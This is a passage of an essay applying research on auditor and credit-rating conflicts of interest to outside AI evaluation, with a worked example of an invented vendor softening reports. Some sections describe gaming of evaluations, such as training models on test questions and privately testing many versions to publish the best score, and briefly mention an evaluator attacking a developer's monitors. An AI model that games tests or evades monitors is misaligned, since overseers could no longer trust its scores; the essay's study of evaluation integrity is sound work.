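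In Habib's tabulation of their results, the share of non-audit fees still had a statistically significant link with the size of discretionary accruals. But its link with meeting forecasts was not statistically significant, and neither was the link between accruals and the total fees a client paid. Chung and Kallapur (2003), with 1,853 observations, found no significant link between fees and accruals.

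DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied going-concern opinions, which are warnings that a company may not survive the coming year. The auditor decides whether to give one, so the researchers did not have to infer the auditor's behaviour from the client's profits. Clients hate these warnings because they can frighten off lenders and help cause a bankruptcy. Among 1,158 financially distressed American companies, auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give the warning. This is probably better evidence of whether auditors will stand up to clients than any accruals study. But it covers only companies in trouble, where an auditor who keeps quiet has a good chance of being found out.

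Academic journals seldom publish replications or studies that find no effect, but in this field they published several. Francis (2004), whom Habib quotes, thought this was partly political, because the accounting establishment disliked the Frankel paper and some academics sympathised with attempts to refute it. The replies may still be right, but this is a reason not to settle the question by counting papers.

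### Which services, and which clients

Some services, such as tax advice, look harmless or even useful. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined restatements, in which a company has to correct accounts it has already published. A restatement is a more direct sign of a failed audit than a large accrual, since the auditor approved figures that turned out to be wrong. In the result Habib tabulates, based on 934 observations, companies that spent a larger share of their fees on tax advice from their auditor had fewer restatements. Robinson (2008) found, in a sample of 209 companies, that tax work was also associated with more accurate going-concern opinions.

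A plausible reason is that a tax adviser has to go through much of the same material as an auditor, and tax authorities check the result independently. Restatements are still an imperfect measure, because they reflect only the errors that someone later discovers.

The effect of selling other services also depends on the client. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners* reports that Larcker and Richardson found a link between non-audit fees and unusual accounting in only 8.5% of the cases they studied. These companies tended to be small, with few institutional investors and a lot of stock held by insiders, which are traditional signs of weak corporate governance. An average across all companies would make what may be a serious problem at a few of them look slight and widespread.

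### What the studies add up to

Habib's meta-analysis pools the results of 45 studies, 38 of which measured non-audit services by their share of total fees. Across the 92,511 observations in those 38 studies, the average correlation between that share and poorer financial reporting was 0.021, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it accounts for only about 0.04% of the variation in reporting quality.

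| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with worse quality | Distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of managed earnings | 12 | 0.029 | Yes |
| Auditors' opinions, and shareholders' votes on auditors | 12 | 0.017 | Yes |
| Caution in reporting good news | 2 | 0.011 | No |
| Restatements | 3 | 0.0006 | No |
| Reactions of investors, lenders and analysts | 9 | 0.019 | Yes |

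The second row is weaker than it looks. Two of its twelve studies measured how many shareholders voted against keeping the auditor or abstained, which reflects shareholders' opinion of the auditor rather than the auditor's conduct. Excluding those two and keeping Habib's own weights for the rest lowers the average to about 0.009, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The three pooled studies of restatements, perhaps the most direct measure of a failed audit, show practically no effect.

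The individual results also differ by more than chance would produce, so the average covers situations where non-audit services do different amounts of harm. Habib left unpublished papers out of the main analysis, which could inflate the average if journals are more likely to publish positive findings.

Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, reviewed the literature again a decade later and reached a similar conclusion. Earlier research shows that people trust audits less when the auditor also sells the client other services, and that tax advice is less of a problem than other work. It does not clearly prove that these services actually make audits worse.

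### Consulting as a distraction

Most of these studies test whether a client that buys consulting gets a worse audit. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality*, looked at clients that don't buy consulting. They reasoned that an office that concentrates on selling other services may put less time and talent into auditing, which could lower the quality of all its clients' audits.

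After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted what auditors could sell to public audit clients, three of today's four biggest accounting firms spun off their consulting arms, but they have since rebuilt them, according to *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4 and Audit Quality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020).

Beardsley and colleagues added up the non-audit fees that each audit office received from all its audit clients, using 29,502 observations from 2005 to 2015. Offices that placed more emphasis on non-audit services had more clients that later restated their accounts. This held even among clients that bought very few of these services, so the fear of losing a particular client's consulting contract can't be the whole explanation. Roddel (2020) explains in *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* that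 the damage appeared when non-audit fees reached about a quarter of what an office earned from its audit clients.

The offices that sold more consulting were not chosen at random, so something else about them, such as pressure on their audit fees, may explain the difference. In a companion study of 561 audit offices between 2004 and 2013, Beardsley, Lassila and Omer found that when clients pressed for lower audit fees, offices turned to more profitable services and the accounts got worse (Mendoza College of Business' *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer*). Low audit fees may therefore be part of why some offices sell so much consulting, and an office short of audit income might cut corners whether or not it sold anything else.

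### Newer evidence for knowledge spillover

Until recently, researchers more often assumed knowledge spillover than measured it. South Korean data allow more direct measurement because they include the hours auditors spend on each client. Yu, Yun and Zang (2026), in *Non-audit services and knowledge spillover*, found that when companies spent a larger share of their fees on other services, their audits took fewer hours and cost less. Hourly rates did not differ significantly, so the saving came from less work rather than a discount.

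Two details support the idea that auditors were learning from the other work. The reduction was larger when the other services were close to auditing and when the auditor was fairly new to the client and so had the most to learn. Clients also received at least some of the benefit as lower audit fees, which eases Simunic's worry that auditors would keep it all.

An auditor who had stopped looking hard would also work fewer hours. Yu and colleagues checked for this with several measures of audit quality and found no evidence of harm. That is reassuring, but the same kind of measures gave conflicting results in the American studies. An earlier conference version, *Non-Audit Services and Knowledge Spillover*, which used data from 2003 to 2019, found that companies buying other services were less likely to change auditor. The companies may have been satisfied, or the commercial bond that worried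 DeAngelo may have grown stronger, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

### Why the answers conflict

Companies and auditors choose each other and agree on which other services the auditor will sell. A careful company may give its auditor more work because it trusts the auditor, while an aggressive company may do so hoping to influence the auditor. If a sample includes both kinds of company, audit quality could on average appear better, worse or no different when the auditor sells more of these services.

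*Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* documents a similar problem in research on whether auditors become more lenient with clients they have served for many years. Long-lasting pairs of clients and auditors differed from short-lived pairs from the start. When the researchers followed the same pairs over time, audit quality did not change. The effect of tenure reported in earlier studies apparently came from differences between kinds of client. Studies of non-audit services may contain the same mistake.

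The measures are noisy too. Habib notes that there is no best model for estimating discretionary accruals, that honest managers may use accruals to signal future growth, and that dishonest ones can manipulate profits in other ways. Because the measures reflect so much besides the auditor's conduct, a real effect of moderate size can appear statistically significant in one sample and not in another.

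Harm to the appearance of independence is easier to detect because investors' reactions are on public record. Francis and Ke (2006), using 16,243 observations, found that share prices responded less to surprises in profits when the auditor earned a higher share of its fees from non-audit work, so investors seemed to trust the figures less. Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in a draft based on data from 2000 to 2002, but their published version, with 21,762 observations from 2001 to 2006, no longer found that the share of non-audit fees mattered to investors. Perhaps investors became less concerned once the law had banned the services that worried them most.

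That possibility limits what all the later research can show. Studies of American public companies after 2002 can test only the services that remained legal, so a finding of little harm from tax advice in 2010 is no evidence that auditors could safely design their clients' accounting systems.

### Experiments on auditors' judgement

An experiment can solve the problem of choice, because the researcher decides who works for whom. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments to test whether people who take a client's side can set that bias aside when later asked for an honest opinion.

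The first used 139 auditors from one of the four biggest firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounting was acceptable. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company, but not by a statistically significant amount.

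The difference of eight percentage points is modest, but these auditors were also under little pressure. Nobody was paying them to please a client, and they did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had good reason to guard against bias, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first helped their clients with a public valuation. The researchers then asked the advisers for a private valuation, told them to be as impartial as possible, and offered them a bonus for coming close to the figure set by a panel of eight professors.

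The professors had valued the company at $14 million. On average, sellers' advisers privately valued it at $17.6 million and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers could earn money for accuracy, so they presumably believed these figures. They knew their role might have influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

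How advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gain and some the chance of future business from the client, and the bias appeared in all three groups. The third experiment paid every adviser a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, and others first chatted with them about their home towns and hobbies. This contact made no significant difference either, but the two sides' valuations again differed, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. More than half of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were.

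Taking a side seems to have been enough. This fits the earlier theory of "moral seduction" from *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If the theory is right, threatening auditors with prison for deliberate dishonesty will have limited effect, because auditors compromised in this way don't think they are being dishonest.

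However, none of the experiments compared auditors who sell consulting with auditors who don't. They show that working for a client biases judgement, which is a problem for any auditor the client hires, even one that sells nothing else. The second and third experiments also used members of the public, who did a short task and had no training or professional standards to restrain them.

*The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* addresses the question more directly, using experimental markets in which some auditors also provided consulting services and others didn't. The planned comparison showed no difference in average audit quality, but quality varied more when auditors also consulted. A further, unplanned analysis suggested that this was because consulting made auditors more cooperative with managers, which improved audits when managers wanted good ones and worsened them when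 they didn't. Because the analysis was unplanned, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but it would help explain why Larcker and Richardson found problems mainly in badly governed companies and why average effects are close to zero.

### What could carry over to AI vendors

The findings on unconscious bias are the most likely to apply to AI evaluation, since they concern people rather than accounting rules. AI evaluators constantly face cases like the five the auditors read, where no rule gives a clear answer. They must decide whether a half-helpful reply about a toxin counts as dangerous, whether an odd score is a warning sign or a bug in the test, and when they have searched long enough. Automatic scoring removes some of this discretion, but a person still chooses the questions and the pass mark. Advisers on fixed fees were also biased, so an evaluator that takes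 no payment, like Transluce at OpenAI, may still favour the developer.

The small average effect in Habib's analysis is not a reliable guide to AI evaluation. Researchers measured it among auditors who work under detailed standards and can lose their reputation or face a lawsuit when accounts turn out to be wrong. AI evaluation is a much younger field, and the harm could be greater where such restraints are weak. The harm could also be smaller if the developers that invite outside evaluators are mostly ones that want to hear bad news. The experimental markets suggest that closeness to such a developer might even improve a vendor's work, while closeness to a careless one would make it worse. Outsiders who rely on the vendor's report would have trouble telling which kind of developer they were dealing with.

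The kind of service probably matters as much in AI as it does in accounting. Software that stores and displays test results has little bearing on whether a model is safe, so a vendor that sells it to a developer could still judge the model fairly impartially, apart from the financial incentive. A vendor that sells a developer a monitoring system and then assesses how well the developer monitors its models is much closer to Andersen's position with the Raptors. The effect of subscriptions is less clear. Beck and colleagues argued in 1988, as Habib recounts, that an auditor learns more from recurring services than from one-off projects, and with less threat to its independence. But a subscription that renews every year is also the kind of future income that DeAngelo thought an auditor would hate to lose.

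Distraction is a likely problem for small vendors with scarce experts. If a firm moves 10 of its 30 specialists from assessments to a product launch, every developer it assesses may get a less thorough assessment, including those that never buy the product. Rules against selling to assessed clients would not help. The threshold of a quarter of fees comes from American accounting offices, though, and there is no reason to expect the same number in AI.

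Knowledge spillover could well be larger for AI than for accounts. Companies prepare their accounts in a standard form that any trained auditor can read, whereas each developer has its own training methods, internal tools and monitors, and changes them often. An evaluator who has worked with them will know where to look for problems. But this knowledge comes from access, which a developer can give without buying other services. METR, for example, learned about OpenAI's monitors by attacking them. The argument for selling other services is strongest where the income pays for experts the vendor could not otherwise afford, or where a developer would open its systems only to a supplier.

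AI researchers could also test the main question better than accountants have. An auditor's opinion covers an entire company for a year, and nobody can rerun the audit with a different firm to see what changes. But a researcher could give the same 500 chatbot answers to two randomly chosen groups of professional evaluators, tell one group that their employer also sells software to the developer, and compare how many answers each group marks as dangerous.

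## Dependence on one client's fees, access and goodwill

An auditor that sells a client only audits may still fear losing it, because audit fees alone can produce the excess profit that DeAngelo called a quasi-rent. But most auditors have other clients, who may leave if they find out that the auditor has covered something up, so DeAngelo did not conclude that auditors paid by their clients are bound to give way.

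### How other clients can keep an auditor honest

Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that DeAngelo expected audit firms competing for a new client to charge less than the first year's audit costs them, because they can make the money back later, when they know the company and work more cheaply. If the client leaves early, the firm loses money on the whole relationship, which gives the client some power over the firm.

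The profits an auditor expects from its other clients discourage it from cheating for any one client. They serve as a "collateral bond", which the auditor forfeits if it is caught. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients has more to forfeit than a firm with ten, so DeAngelo concluded in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) that larger firms should be more independent.

Suppose Tarnside, the invented vendor, has found serious faults in Osier's chatbot and is deciding how to report them. Osier brings Tarnside $2 million of profit a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $20 million today, since $20 million invested at 10% would pay $2 million a year indefinitely. An honest, adverse report would raise the chance of losing Osier by 30 percentage points, so its expected cost is 30% of $20 million, or $6 million.

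If Tarnside softens the report, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing its other business, which is worth $60 million. The expected cost is $3 million, so a vendor that cared only about money would soften the report. The table shows what happens if Osier also buys a licence for Tarnside's testing tool, which doubles the profit at stake, and if Tarnside's other business is worth more.

| Situation | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of softening it | Cheaper choice |
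|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments only, other business worth $60 million | $6 million | $3 million | Soften |
| Tool licence added, other business worth $60 million | $12 million | $3 million | Soften |
| Assessments only, other business worth $150 million | $6 million | $7.5 million | Report honestly |
| Tool licence added, other business worth $150 million | $12 million | $7.5 million | Soften |

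In this example, a bigger vendor is more honest, but selling Osier the tool can reverse that. At these odds, Tarnside does better by being honest only if its other business is worth more than six times what Osier is worth to it, because 30 points is six times 5%. That threshold is $120 million without the licence and $240 million with it.

The example assumes that Osier's profits would last forever, that Osier would cancel the licence and the assessments together, and that Tarnside, if exposed, would lose all its other business but face no fines or lawsuits. It also assumes that Osier would remain a client after the exposure. Dropping that last assumption adds $1 million or $2 million to the cost of softening, which changes none of the choices in the table.

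Other assumptions matter more, such as that Tarnside calculates deliberately. The threat of losing business might do little to reduce the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found.

The chance of exposure also depends on whether anyone else can examine Osier's chatbot. If a second evaluator had the same access as Tarnside and raised the chance from 5% to 15%, the expected cost of softening would rise from $3 million to $9 million. Tarnside would then report honestly with only $60 million of other business, provided it had not sold the licence.

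The most doubtful assumption is that other clients would leave. In DeAngelo's account, companies won't pay for an independent audit from a firm that investors don't trust. But a developer may want a certificate only because a regulator requires one. If the regulator accepts certificates from any vendor, news that Tarnside is lenient could even bring in customers.

Simunic and Stein also objected that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall much as they get to know a client, and they found the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering an error very vague. A vendor with a lot to lose has a reason to report the faults it finds, but it may still be bad at finding them.

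### Large clients of local audit offices

If dependence on fees makes auditors lenient, their most important clients should get the easiest audits. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested this on 6,747 American companies that used one of the five biggest accounting firms in 1996. No client accounted for even 0.2% of the combined sales of its audit firm's clients. But local offices sign the contracts and issue the reports, and the average client accounted for about 8% of the total for its office. Partners in an office might lose income and staff if a big client left, even though the loss would barely affect the firm as a whole.

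The researchers found no sign that offices favoured their important clients. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash, 224 received a going-concern warning. The researchers estimated that a client whose share of the office's business was ten percentage points higher had about 13% higher odds of a warning, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a wider sample of 4,952 companies, important clients had smaller discretionary accruals, a clearly significant result. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li as also finding that auditors are stricter with clients that are large for their office.

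Reynolds and Francis argue that this is because a mistake about a large client is more dangerous. They point out that if General Motors had lost a tenth of its market value, a lawsuit for that loss would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. The same risk could change Tarnside's choice. If exposure also brought an $80 million lawsuit, the expected cost of softening the report would rise from $3 million to $7 million, which is more than honest reporting would cost.

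The study's measure of importance is crude, however. The researchers did not have the fees, so they used the logarithm of each client's sales, which shrinks large differences. A company with sales of $1 billion counts as only 1.5 times as important as one with sales of $10 million. A client's score therefore depends heavily on how many other listed clients its office had, and the clients with high scores are mostly those of small offices. This makes the result hard to reconcile with *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, which found that larger offices were stricter even after allowing for each client's relative size. That finding is closer to DeAngelo's prediction, though large offices may be stricter simply because they have more experienced auditors.

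Francis sent a draft of the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when the regulator was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. In the covering letter, Francis argued there was no evidence that dependence on large clients' fees made auditors lenient. Francis signed the letter as the KPMG Distinguished Research Professor, and KPMG is one of the five firms in the study. A reasonable outsider would want to know about this connection, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

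Enron collapsed about a year later. Andersen had a worldwide business to lose and still decided it could manage the risks of keeping Enron as a client. A reassuring average across clients therefore does not rule out disaster with a particular one.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, from AAA downwards. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating, and investors rely on it. Dependence is easier to study here than in auditing, because several agencies often rate the same company and researchers can compare their ratings with later defaults to see which were too generous.

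Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark for S&P's. In their sample of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it charged investors, and about the same ratings once it charged issuers. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose lower credit quality gave the issuer more need of a generous rating.

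Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same change and found that once issuers paid them, agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed reason is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information, as with knowledge spillover in auditing. Private information probably matters most for weaker companies, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues attribute to conflicts of interest could partly reflect better-informed ratings.

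Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, studied a market in which a few issuers repeatedly used the same three rating agencies. Structured debt consists of securities backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages, and divided into slices with different levels of risk. For each deal, they measured how much of the issuer's structured debt the agency had rated in the six months before and after it. They compared how different agencies treated the same issuer, adjusting for late payments on the underlying loans and for protections such as insurance.

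The main sample has 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency, from 1999 to 2011. Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. An increase of one standard deviation in business (roughly four times as much) was associated with a 41% reduction in the extra interest that the ratings implied. That is only about 0.04 percentage points of interest for the average deal, but the deals were huge.

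The effect was stronger for complicated deals with many slices, and nearly three times as strong in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 as in ordinary years. Both results fit DeAngelo's argument, since outsiders are less likely to catch a generous rating when a deal is hard to understand or few borrowers are defaulting. The biggest clients did not seem to deserve better treatment. On average, Moody's withheld its top grade from 33% of a deal, but from only 26% of a deal by the largest tenth of its clients, and late payments were more common among the loans behind those clients' deals.

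The study can't fully establish whether agencies favour issuers to keep their business or issuers take their business to agencies that already rate them generously. Issuers could shop around cheaply because they typically paid the full fee only if the agency issued the rating. An AI evaluation vendor would be in a similar position if its fee depended on the developer agreeing to publish its report.

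Efing and Hau also discuss why concern for their reputations might not have restrained the agencies. Some investors trust ratings without checking them, and some benefit from inflated ratings because financial regulations treat highly rated debt more leniently. Such investors, like the client, have little reason to punish an agency for generous ratings.

The closest test of how selling other services affects ratings comes from India, where a 2010 rule made rating agencies disclose which issuers also paid them for services such as risk-management advice. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) covers 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought such services at some point. After allowing for industry, the buyers' ratings were about three notches higher than other companies' (a notch is a single step, such as A to A+). Most of that difference arose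 because stronger companies bought more advice, not because of favouritism.

The researchers compared ratings of the same company in the same year by an agency that sold it other services and one that did not. With this comparison, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.3 notches. It was about one notch for companies whose agencies disagreed and whose rating fell just short of a level that matters under regulations or contracts. Ratings also rose with the amount paid.

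Companies that bought other services from the rating agencies later defaulted more often than non-buyers with the same rating, by about one percentage point a year, against an average default rate of 3.8%. If the agencies had only learned good news while advising buyers, buyers should have defaulted less. Baghai and Becker accept that companies might instead have learned how to fool the agencies' models, but the result is the same for an investor who relied on the rating. The difference appeared even though the agencies sold the other services through separate subsidiaries, with rules meant to keep commercial pressure away from the analysts.

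This is stronger evidence than most audit studies offer, because a company has only one auditor at a time and nobody can see what another would have concluded. But a small American study by Butler and Cornaggia, which Baghai and Becker cite, found no significant link between an issuer's fee and its rating, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

The problem has also persisted despite some heavy penalties. S&P settled a US government lawsuit over its structured-debt ratings for $1.375 billion in 2015. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied companies whose borrowing costs rise automatically when their rating falls. Agencies were less likely to downgrade these companies, and slower to do so, when a downgrade would raise their costs, especially if they were among the agency's most profitable clients. Herpfer and Maturana conclude that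 government settlements have not prevented inflated ratings.

### Access, jobs and other payments in kind

AI evaluators can depend on fees in the same way. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small and could come to rely on regular contracts from one developer. This is partly why they want assessors to be chosen and paid through a common fund. But much of what a developer gives an evaluator is not money, such as access and goodwill.

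Early access to models is probably the most valuable thing a developer gives an evaluator. An evaluator that sees a model before its release can publish while interest is high, and one that works inside a developer can study things outsiders can't. This attracts staff, donations and paying customers. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant such access under individual contracts whose terms outsiders seldom see, and developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

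Lost access is harder to replace than lost fees. Tarnside can replace Osier's fees with another developer's, but only Osier can let Tarnside examine Osier's models. A cap on the share of income that may come from one client would not limit this dependence, because access is not income.

An evaluator can buy computing power elsewhere, but large tests are expensive, and the developer may be the only one able to run an unreleased model. OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. This looks harmless for a short pilot, and it would be odd to make a non-profit pay to test OpenAI's models. But over several years, an evaluator could come to plan its research around computing power that one developer might withdraw.

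Joint papers bring researchers credit rather than money, and publications help them build careers. A developer can also offer data and experiments that a small organisation could not produce alone. A researcher who hopes to write another paper with a developer's safety team has a reason to keep disagreements friendly. Joint work can still produce findings that are unfavourable to the developer, as Apollo's research with OpenAI did, so much of the risk depends on who can stop publication.

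Job offers affect individual evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites METR's disclosure that one of the evaluators in its assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Nothing in Bak-Coleman's account suggests that this changed the findings, and METR deserves some credit for disclosing it. But DeAngelo's argument applies poorly here because the evaluation vendor would suffer most of the damage if someone exposed a softened report, while the person who wrote it might already be working for the developer at a much higher salary. The local partners in Reynolds and Francis's study likewise had more to lose from an important client's departure than their firm did.

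Hoping for a job with the developer could also make an evaluator tougher. A developer that wants good safety researchers may be most impressed by someone who finds a fault its own staff missed. That would encourage evaluators to find technical problems, but probably not to publish conclusions that embarrass the managers in charge of hiring.

An evaluator may also hope to be invited back. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to put pressure on it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds. Readers of AI evaluations have no comparable market price or default record from which to judge whether a long relationship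 has made an evaluator too generous.

### Evaluators that take no money

An evaluator that takes no fees from a developer may still depend on it as much as a paid one does. Suppose a non-profit takes no money from developers and lives on donations of $6 million a year. Donors support it partly because it has access to several developers, and losing access to one of them would cost it $1 million a year in donations. At the same 10% discount rate, that access is worth $10 million. If an adverse report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, the expected cost is $3 million. If the non-profit softened the report and was exposed, it would lose all its donations, worth $60 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of softening the report is also $3 million.

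An evaluator depends much less on one developer when it has many others to evaluate. If every developer were equally valuable to Tarnside, it would need more than six besides Osier before honesty was in its interest at the original odds. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that specialises in them may never have enough alternatives. But if an adverse report raised the chance of losing a developer by only 10 percentage points, three others would be enough. A developer that publicly commits to continued access, and would have to answer awkward questions if it broke that commitment, therefore makes its evaluators less dependent without paying them anything.

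Evaluators have some bargaining power too. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims needs a credible evaluator to examine them, and there are few. If Osier dropped Tarnside after a harsh report, people would probably guess that the report was the reason.

The calculation leaves out that many non-profit evaluators also care about safety for its own sake. This would usually favour an honest report, but it can also give them a respectable reason to soften one. An evaluator may believe that milder wording this year will preserve its access, so that it can catch something much more dangerous next year. It might be right, but this year's report would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

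Donors who have invested in AI companies can also create a dependence, and Bak-Coleman complains that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard does not require evaluators to disclose those investments. An evaluator with many small donors would depend less on any one of them, but it would still need access from the same few developers.

Apollo publicly complained about its access at OpenAI, and METR published a worrying report after working at Anthropic, although both hoped to keep working with developers. Evaluators therefore do sometimes risk losing developers' goodwill. It is much harder to know how often they hold back, because an evaluator that softens a finding to protect its access has little reason to tell anyone.

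## Shared test questions, training data and models

An evaluator that gains nothing from a developer's goodwill can still miss the same faults as the developer. The failure rate that Tarnside reported in June was too low because Osier had trained its chatbot on the test questions, not because of Tarnside's fees. This is a common-cause error, in which two checks go wrong together because they share data, tools, models or methods.

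### How much a second checker adds

Suppose Osier's own tests miss 20% of the dangerous faults in its chatbot, and Tarnside's audit also misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, Tarnside catches 80% of the faults that Osier missed, and only 4% of all faults go undetected. If Tarnside misses exactly the same faults as Osier, the audit finds nothing new and 20% go undetected.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 when one checker's misses are unrelated to the other's, and with equal miss rates it is 1 when they coincide completely. If the two miss rates are p_A and p_B, the share of faults that both miss is:

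p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B))

The first part is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra caused by correlation. With both miss rates at 0.2, the extra is 0.16ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Share of all faults that both miss | Share of Osier's missed faults that Tarnside catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | None |

Hiring more checkers helps less when they are correlated. If every pair among n checkers has the same correlation ρ, together they provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent checkers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones and a hundred to about 1.98, and the total stays below 2 however many are hired.

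The same problem arose earlier in software engineering, where some engineers hoped to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea with 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written independently from one specification. Each version was very reliable by itself, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

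Supporters of the voting method objected, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) then examined the faults and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

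Evaluators that share nothing can still tend to miss the same faults, and the usual explanation is that some faults are hard for everybody to find. Suppose Osier and Tarnside both catch the obvious half of the chatbot's faults, and each misses 40% of the other half, or 20% overall. Even if they share nothing, both will miss 16% of the hard faults. That is 8% of all faults, twice the 4% expected if their misses were unrelated. Shared questions, data or models add to a correlation that was probably there already.

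### Training towards the test

A developer that has the test questions can train a model on the answers, which makes the test nearly worthless. Less obviously, it can run every experimental version of the model on the test and keep whichever changes raise the score. This fits the model to the test even if the questions never appear in its training data.

Both possibilities came up in the dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Many people, including some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, believed no developer could see them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

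Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, in a revised version of its paper. The extent of that support became widely known only the following month, after a contractor published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 launch.

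Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the contractor's post and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could still use the problems to steer its research, and a contributor to the benchmark asked how anyone could check such a promise. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

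The held-out set could have helped to verify OpenAI's score for o3, but it wasn't ready. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems, The Decoder reported.

None of this shows that OpenAI inflated the score. But readers in December had no way to know that the company reporting the result also had most of the answers. OpenAI got them because it paid Epoch AI, which is probably also why the disclosure came so late. The doubt about the score comes from OpenAI's access, and would have been the same if Epoch AI had provided the problems for free.

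Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they take part. It now discloses on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also sells access to the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of open problems, and it has committed not to give any company exclusive access.

A developer that doesn't know a test's questions in advance can still gain an advantage by taking the test many times and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing members of the public two anonymous answers to a prompt and asking which is better. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers could privately test many unreleased versions and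 publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

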